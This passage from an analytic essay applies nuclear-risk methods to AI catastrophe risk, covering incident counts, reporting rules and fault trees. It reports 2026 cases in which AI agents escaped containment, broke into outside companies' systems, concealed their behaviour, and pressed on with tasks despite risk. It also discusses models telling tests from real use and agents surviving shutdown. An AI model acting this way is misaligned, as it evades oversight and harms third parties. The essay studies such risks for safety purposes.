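The most serious cases are public mainly because companies chose to publish them. One disclosure can lead to others, as OpenAI's did, but companies that do not search their records will not find incidents to disclose.

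Public databases depend on what others report. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor collects news articles and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. This process can misclassify events. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) classifies the case as a hazard because no direct harm had occurred, although the entry describes breaches at Hugging Face and another company. Under Perset and Aranda's definitions, financial or reputational damage to either company would make it an incident.

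Reporting laws could fill some of the gaps, but they mostly apply only after harm has occurred. According to *Serious Incident (AI Definition)*, an incident is serious under the EU's AI Act only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting such incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches. A near miss alone does not require a report, and the code asks for data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident.

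California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, goes a little further. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. OpenAI's agents that concealed their behavior might qualify, but the false tip in Philadelphia would not. American reactor operators, by contrast, have to report failed safety equipment even if the failure had no consequences.

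### What a rising count can mean

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to figures from the AI Index, an annual survey, that RockCyber cites. That is a rise of 55 percent. The number of recorded incidents $N$ is roughly

$$N = E \times r \times d,$$

where $E$ is exposure, meaning the amount of use, $r$ is the number of incidents per unit of use, and $d$ is the share of incidents that reach the database. If use and reporting had stayed the same, AI would have become 55 percent more dangerous per use. If use had doubled, it would have become 22 percent safer. If reporting had also improved by a quarter, it would have become 38 percent safer. The count alone can't show which of these happened.

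Changes in $d$ can be large. The AI Incident Database added 109 entries from February to April 2026 and 148 in the next three months, but many described older events. Atherton, who compiles the roundups, noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo and searched back through the local press, which produced a cluster of entries. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

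The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is a weak measure of safety, because it also falls when journalists write more about AI companies' profits.

Exposure is hard to measure, even inside one company. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The British institute's involved nine runs out of 43, a rate almost 5,000 times as high. The two rates cover different models and different kinds of misconduct, and most of Anthropic's runs may never have given a model a reason to attack anything outside. Counting only runs with an open connection and no easy solution would measure exposure better, much as counting crises works better than counting years for nuclear war.

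### Early steps or ordinary faults

Anthropic at first took the reassuring view of its own cases, describing them in July as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. A good deal supports this view, since the filters were off, the network was misconfigured, and the models kept to their assigned task. According to PBS, the company said that safety testing comes before release because nobody yet knows what a model can do.

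Anthropic also made real repairs. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, the company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

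By September, though, Anthropic had changed its mind about the cause. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the target was real, it usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A correct network setting would have prevented the incidents but left this tendency in place, and Anthropic's tests before release had not shown how severe it was.

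The better argument for treating the AI incidents as early steps toward disaster is that a minor incident can reveal a mistake that later causes a serious accident. The stuck valve at the Davis-Besse reactor looked minor until operators made the same mistake at Three Mile Island. The AI incidents also did little harm, and the last steps of any path to catastrophe were still far off, so counting steps alone would rate most of them as minor. Anthropic has published its findings and changed its tests, but in those tests the newer models still took the harmful action almost a third of the time.

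## Applying the nuclear methods to AI

The same two kinds of evidence now exist for AI as for nuclear deterrence, a list of near misses and a record of no catastrophe. But counting years without a catastrophe gives a much weaker result for AI, because people use AI far more each year than the year before.

### A record that never gets longer

Suppose that the use of AI doubles every year and that the chance of a catastrophe is proportional to use. Measured in years at today's level, the latest year counts as one, the year before it as a half, the year before that as a quarter, and so on:

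$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2.$$

All past use therefore amounts to two years at today's level. If catastrophes follow a Poisson process with a rate of $\lambda$ a year at that level, the chance of having had none so far is $e^{-2\lambda}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit of 1.5 catastrophes a year, about forty times the limit for nuclear war after 81 years without one.

A limit of 1.5 a year excludes almost nothing, and the record is of little help in comparing lower risks. The chance of a clean record so far is 98 percent if the risk at today's level is 1 percent a year, and 82 percent if it is 10 percent. The record therefore favors the lower risk by only 1.2 to one, whereas 81 years without nuclear war favor 1 percent over 10 percent by more than 2,000 to one.

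Waiting doesn't lower the limit while use keeps doubling every year. Ten years from now, all past use would again equal two years of use at the level reached by then, so the limit would still be 1.5 a year. The next year would also contain as much use as all earlier years together. With a uniform prior on the rate, this gives a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe within a year, and the Jeffreys prior gives 29 percent. The two priors gave the same figures for nuclear war over the next 81 years. These figures are not reliable forecasts for AI, because they come almost entirely from the priors.

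If use tripled each year, the limit would be 2 a year instead of 1.5. If growth stopped today, ten more years without an event would lower the limit from 1.5 to 0.25 a year, which is still very high.

### What billions of uses can show

An optimist could reply that years are the wrong unit. People have used AI systems billions of times, and by the rule of three, a billion uses without a catastrophe put the risk below three in a billion per use. In *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, analysts fix the unit of exposure before they estimate anything, and one request or one session is a suitable unit. The result is useful because it rules out a one in a million chance that an ordinary conversation with a chatbot will set off a catastrophe.

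The tiny limit per use and the huge limit per year contain the same information. Suppose people have used AI a trillion times, half of them in the latest year. The limit is then three in a trillion per use, and multiplying it by half a trillion uses a year gives a limit of 1.5 events a year. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the same effect in law. A harm can look very improbable in a single interaction but quite probable over a year, because the chances add up across people and over time.

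The uses counted must also be ones that could have led to a catastrophe. *R-BED* separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that the failure causes harm despite the controls. A failure in most chatbot conversations could not lead to mass harm, so a billion conversations without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk from agents that can reach outside computers.

Neither limit covers more capable systems. Suppose a catastrophe requires an agent that can keep running after its developer tries to shut it down, and no system so far could do that. Then the relevant exposure is zero, however many uses there have been, and the record sets no limit on the risk. Similarly, the years before 1949 provide no evidence about mutual deterrence, because only one country had the bomb. The lack of a catastrophe so far gives some reassurance about using present systems for another year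 at about the present level, but a company that wants to release a much more capable model needs other evidence.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Two of the three researchers behind the 2013 false-alarm model later drew a fault tree for AI. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, consider a superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. Each version builds a more intelligent one, until the result can dominate the world and uses that power to cause a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

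- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People create a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they consider many of the inputs too uncertain. The total would depend heavily on those inputs. If each condition has a 50 percent chance, given that the ones before it hold, the total is 1.6 percent, and if each has an 80 percent chance, it is 26 percent.

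They are also unsure how the failures combine. They mark some gates "AND/OR?" because researchers disagree about what would make an AI's goals safe. Suppose two safety measures each have an independent 30 percent chance of failing. If either measure is enough by itself, the chance of disaster is 9 percent, but if both are necessary, it is 51 percent. Their account of containment is also ambiguous. They write that it fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the measures to contain the resulting superintelligence fail, but in the next sentence they require both to fail. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 75 percent under the first version and 25 percent under the second.

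The nuclear model's numbers were poor, but its structure was fairly clear: an alarm, its promotion and a decision to launch. For superintelligence, the structure itself is disputed. The tree is still useful for finding places to intervene, which is one of its stated purposes. It also helps show where the break-ins of 2026 fit. They provide evidence about one part of the third condition, keeping an AI confined, and almost none about the other five conditions.

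### Estimates from attacks that already happen

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why reactor methods don't transfer directly to AI. An engineer can estimate the risk of a power failure by combining the failure rates of generators, breakers and transformers. A neural network has no comparable parts, and it may fail in ways its designers never listed. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to place each likelihood and severity in a broad band, for instance one order of magnitude wide, and to write down every assumption. The method produces a report card for a particular system.

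Giving bands is more honest than giving exact figures, but it does not make estimates from long chains any more precise. If the probability of each of four steps could lie anywhere in a tenfold range, their product could lie anywhere in a 10,000-fold range.

The research organization SaferAI has gone furthest in quantifying AI risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, presents models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The result is an expected yearly loss in dollars, calculated for attackers with and without help from AI.

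| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attacks, success and damage without AI | Threat intelligence, past cases and expert review |
| What AI can do | Scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench |
| How much AI helps, for ransomware against smaller companies | Nine cybersecurity experts, in two rounds |
| How much AI helps, for all nine kinds of attack | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the roles of five invented experts |

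In seven of the nine models, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss, and an AI able to do all the tasks in both sets raised it further. AI seemed to lower the loss in the other two models, which cover espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who thought clumsy AI tools would hinder attackers and often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded the most expensive cases.

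For the ransomware model that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Because these differences multiply, the increase in total risk based on the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the simulated ones. The risk estimates from the eight models without human input could therefore be far too low. The human experts were not always careful either, and one gave a figure a third as large as the baseline, apparently having ignored it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

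These models can start from a measured baseline because ransomware attacks are frequent, but a catastrophe has no such baseline. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which lists Seth Baum among its advisers and reviewers, SaferAI says its approach could extend to biological weapons and loss of control over AI. But in an online discussion of SaferAI's essay *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a team member says they are trying a very different and more qualitative method for loss of control.

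The essay argues that an early risk estimate can get the total wrong and still identify the right danger, and it gives an example from reactor safety. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first systematic estimate of accident probabilities at nuclear plants. Critics attacked the study, and the NRC partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the large failures regulators worried about, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with minor events.

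A commenter objects that reactor models capture much more of what determines the risk than models of cybercrime do, and would rather ask experts directly for the expected damage. The commenter argues that multiplying separate factors ignores how profitable attacks attract more attackers and how victims improve their defenses. If experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, the commenter also argues, the model merely hides their disagreement in a structure that the organizers chose. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single broad question may leave each of them imagining a different scenario. It would like to ask both kinds of question and compare the answers, but has lacked the time and money. That comparison seems the right test, since Tetlock and Lebow's experts gave inconsistent answers when they judged the parts and the whole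 separately.

Nobody can yet check any of these models against an AI catastrophe because none has happened, and near misses are poorly documented. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, contrasts AI with floods, where insurers can compare a model with the historical record. The paper suggests building several models with different assumptions. Two models could give very different estimates of yearly damage and still show that the same safety measure would help most. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler trusted their comparisons between policies more than their totals for a similar reason.

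### A short chain with stated ranges

A rough calculation shows where the uncertainty lies. It uses the path from the previous section, in which an agent breaks out and does enormous damage before anyone can stop it. The first range allows for the about six cases that became public in 2026 and for others that did not. The other ranges are invented.

| Input | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
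| Cases a year in which agents enter outside systems | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Chance that they go unnoticed long enough to act | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Chance that they then secure copies or access that would survive a shutdown | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| Chance that they then reach something vital and cause a catastrophe | 0.01% | 10% | 1,000 |

Multiplying the low values gives one catastrophe every 20 million years, and multiplying the high values gives one every four years. If each input is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the median risk is about 0.01 percent a year and the mean is about 0.15 percent. As in the 2013 nuclear model, a few combinations of high values pull the mean far above the median.

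The high total is five million times the low one. Learning the exact number of break-ins would reduce that factor to 500,000, and learning the exact chance of the last step would reduce it to 5,000. Better incident reports are useful for other reasons, but they can't determine the yearly figure because no incident has come near the last step. The chance of the last step has the same role here as the probability of escalation has in every estimate of the risk of nuclear war.

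The calculation also treats the steps as independent. Jackson and colleagues note that an AI model's abilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Suppose two steps each succeed one time in ten. Both succeed one time in a hundred if they are independent, but one time in ten if the same agents succeed at both. Most current risk models still assume independence, partly because ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be linked.

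### Copies, repairs and tests

Millions of people can use copies of the same AI model, and the copies share its faults. Suppose each of a million copies has a one in 1,000 chance of a dangerous fault. If the faults are independent, about 1,000 copies have one, and a long clean record would make the one in 1,000 estimate very hard to believe. If the fault is in the model itself, there is a 99.9 percent chance that no copy has it and a 0.1 percent chance that they all do. We should then expect a clean record even if the estimate is correct.

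For faults of this kind, each model counts as roughly one trial. If twenty models were released without a catastrophe, the upper limit would be 14 percent per model, no matter how many people used them.

AI companies also change their systems much faster than governments change their arsenals. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, an estimate based on Mythos 5 would be nearly three times too high for the two newer models. In other situations, an estimate based on an older model could be too low, because a new model may have abilities and faults that nobody has seen.

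If the count of years without a catastrophe restarts after each major change, survived near misses provide little evidence of safety. With ten near misses a year, the formula $\lambda/(\lambda T+2)$ gives 0.012 catastrophes a year after 81 years but 0.83 after one year. The second figure comes mostly from the uniform prior, and one year is too short to correct a bad prior. One way around this problem is to make forecasts conditional on AI progress. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about several kinds of harm under specific scenarios of how fast AI advances.

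Tests could replace some of the missing experience if AI models behaved the same way in tests as in real use, as a reactor's feedwater pump does. But models have been learning to tell safety tests from real use, according to Fattahi (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of a review backed by more than 30 countries. A thousand clean test runs would normally put the rate of misconduct below 0.3 percent. If a model recognized 99 percent of the tests and always behaved well in those, only the ten runs it didn't recognize would be informative, and the limit would rise to 26 percent. Tests could also overstate misconduct, since Hsu and Arnesen found that OpenAI's agents behaved worse in tests than in comparable real use.

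The most basic difference from nuclear war is that people who worry about AI disagree about what the catastrophe would look like. Nuclear war can begin in many ways, but every path ends with someone using a nuclear weapon. For AI, Barrett and Baum describe a machine that improves itself, SaferAI criminals with better tools, and the chain above an agent that escapes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers dangers that emerge gradually from variations in everyday work, without any single control failing. An incident can be a near miss on one of these paths and irrelevant to the rest. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model covering only a few scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk, which makes it a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

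### Whether the nuclear comparison is sound

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI should play no part in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases or a reliable theory, and that AI offers neither. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. For AI, forecasters have only personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent.

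A track record reveals little about how well someone forecasts rare events. In one thought experiment, two forecasters always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Telling from their scores which is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

Most of this also applies to nuclear war, as Nelson and Montgomery's similar case against numerical estimates shows. But in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI risk from nuclear risk. They call a risk speculative if we don't know whether it is really zero but could find out through further research. Their example is an asteroid that in early 2025 had an estimated 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They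 consider catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals speculative in this sense, but not nuclear war, where the uncertainty is mainly about how events will unfold.

The distinction is real, but it matters less than they suggest. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the risk from AI is zero and a 10 percent chance that it is 5 percent a year. The risk in the first year is 0.5 percent, the same as if the annual risk were known to be 0.5 percent. Over fifty years, the speculative risk adds up to 9 percent and the known one to 22 percent. Uncertainty about a risk is therefore a reason to do more research and to distrust long projections, but not to ignore the risk this year. The true rate of nuclear war is also quite uncertain, which is partly why Waltz and Sagan disagree. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also rejects setting "speculative"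 risks aside.

A reader of the essay on probabilities points out that uncertainty weakens arguments against restricting AI as well as arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, even though they consider that effect impossible to estimate. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, which is a defensible political principle but doesn't reduce the risk.

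Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary caution to catch dangerous systems early, because an AI has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. The break-ins of 2026 are a problem for this argument, because nobody decided to trust those agents with other companies' computers, and in several cases a wrong network setting gave them access. But the break-ins also support Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to put most defenses in the places an attack would reach, since Hugging Face, the target, detected its intruders before OpenAI did.

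For accidents, they consider nuclear power a better comparison than nuclear weapons. The harm from a reactor accident falls mostly on the country that allowed it, so governments have little reason to compete by lowering standards. This seems right for a hospital or a power grid that uses AI badly, but less convincing for software that can spread. They themselves warn that if many products rely on one AI model, an attacker can exploit the same weakness in all of them, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

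*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, considers biological weapons the most concrete catastrophic risk, and one that doesn't require an AI to have its own goals. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* answers that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not AI is involved. They add that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while rivals can match the best AI within months. Even if nuclear weapons and AI posed equally large risks, controls that work for one might fail for the other.

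Other writers use nuclear close calls directly as a warning about AI. The remark in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* about a computer in Petrov's place is a good argument against automating the decision to launch, because automation would remove the barrier of a skeptical officer. The argument is harder to apply to AI in general, because Petrov helped by departing from procedure, while the AI agents of 2026 did harm by working around the limits on them. Lucky escapes from nuclear war also can't show that an AI catastrophe is likely, since the two have different steps and barriers.

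The nuclear method that transfers best to AI is dividing a feared event into steps and asking which of them have happened. The yearly risk estimates don't transfer, and neither does the reassurance of many years without nuclear use.

### Questions to ask about the next near miss

A headline about an AI near miss rarely contains enough to change an estimate. These questions would help to decide whether it should.

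1. Which catastrophe was it a step toward, and which steps had already happened? If nobody can name the later steps, it may be an ordinary fault.
2. What stopped it? A safeguard that someone designed and tested is more likely to work again than a spam filter or a small target.
3. Which barriers did it never reach? Their strength is as uncertain as before.
4. How many similar runs ended without trouble, and in how many of those could the same thing have happened?
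5. Do other copies or other companies' models have the same fault?
6. Did the AI model treat the situation as a test, and what does it do when researchers run it again?
7. Did the repair remove the cause or only close the route the model happened to take?
8. Who found it, and after how long? If an outsider noticed by chance, there are probably more cases that nobody has found.
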